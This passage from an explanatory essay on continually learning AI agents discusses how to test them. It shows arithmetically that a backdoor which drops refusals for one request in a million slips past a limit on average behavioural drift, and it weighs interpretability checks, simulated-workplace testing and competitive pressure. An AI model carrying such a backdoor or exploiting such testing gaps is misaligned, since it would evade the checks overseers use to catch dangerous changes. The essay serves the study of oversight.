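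Here *x* is a request and ε is the limit. Suppose a backdoor lowers the chance of refusal from 99% to 1%, but only for one request in a million. This adds about 0.0000045 to the average drift. A harmless change to every reply, such as using one of two greetings 60% of the time instead of 50%, adds about 0.02, more than 4,000 times as much. A limit on average drift would therefore catch the greeting change long before the backdoor. Testers would have to look separately for changes in dangerous situations, and they may not know what triggers the backdoor.

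Another possibility is to check the parts of the network that produce refusals, rather than sample its behaviour. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thinks this could reveal damage early, but existing methods describe a network at one moment and do not yet track it well as it learns.

When each customer's agent learns separately, a bad lesson does less harm. A dishonest supplier, for example, might corrupt one company's agent without affecting the rest. But if 10,000 customers each had an agent whose weights changed daily, there would be 3.65 million versions a year. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to test a general-purpose system after every change. They propose letting copies learn for a long time in controlled settings before release, pausing them at intervals to test how they have changed, and using the results to predict which deployed agents are likely to develop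 problems.

Simulated workplaces would be well suited to testing how an agent changes as it learns. A developer could put an agent through six months of work at fifty fictional companies, some with impatient clerks or dishonest suppliers, and check each month whether it still questions a doubtful invoice. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that small differences in experience might grow into large differences in behaviour, as small disturbances do in the weather. Fifty good results also wouldn't rule out a bad result after a rare series of events. The researchers therefore recommend designing agents that learn only as far ahead as testers can predict, with a mechanism that pauses or reverses learning when predictions fail.

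Separate weights may also cost too much for small customers. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 runs most efficiently when it generates more than 2,400 pieces of text at once from the same weights. A large company might have that much work for its own version, but a single user might pay over 100 times as much for the same computation. Small sets of extra weights or notes would avoid most of this cost.

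Competition could make any of these arrangements harder to keep. Patel expects that if models improve mainly through use, laboratories will release their best ones sooner, because each month of delay gives a rival a month of experience. He also expects them to offer discounts to companies that let a model train on their sessions, or to withhold the best models from those that refuse. A laboratory that tested each update for three months would be safer to buy from, but its customers might see a rival laboratory's agent learn their approval rules in a week.
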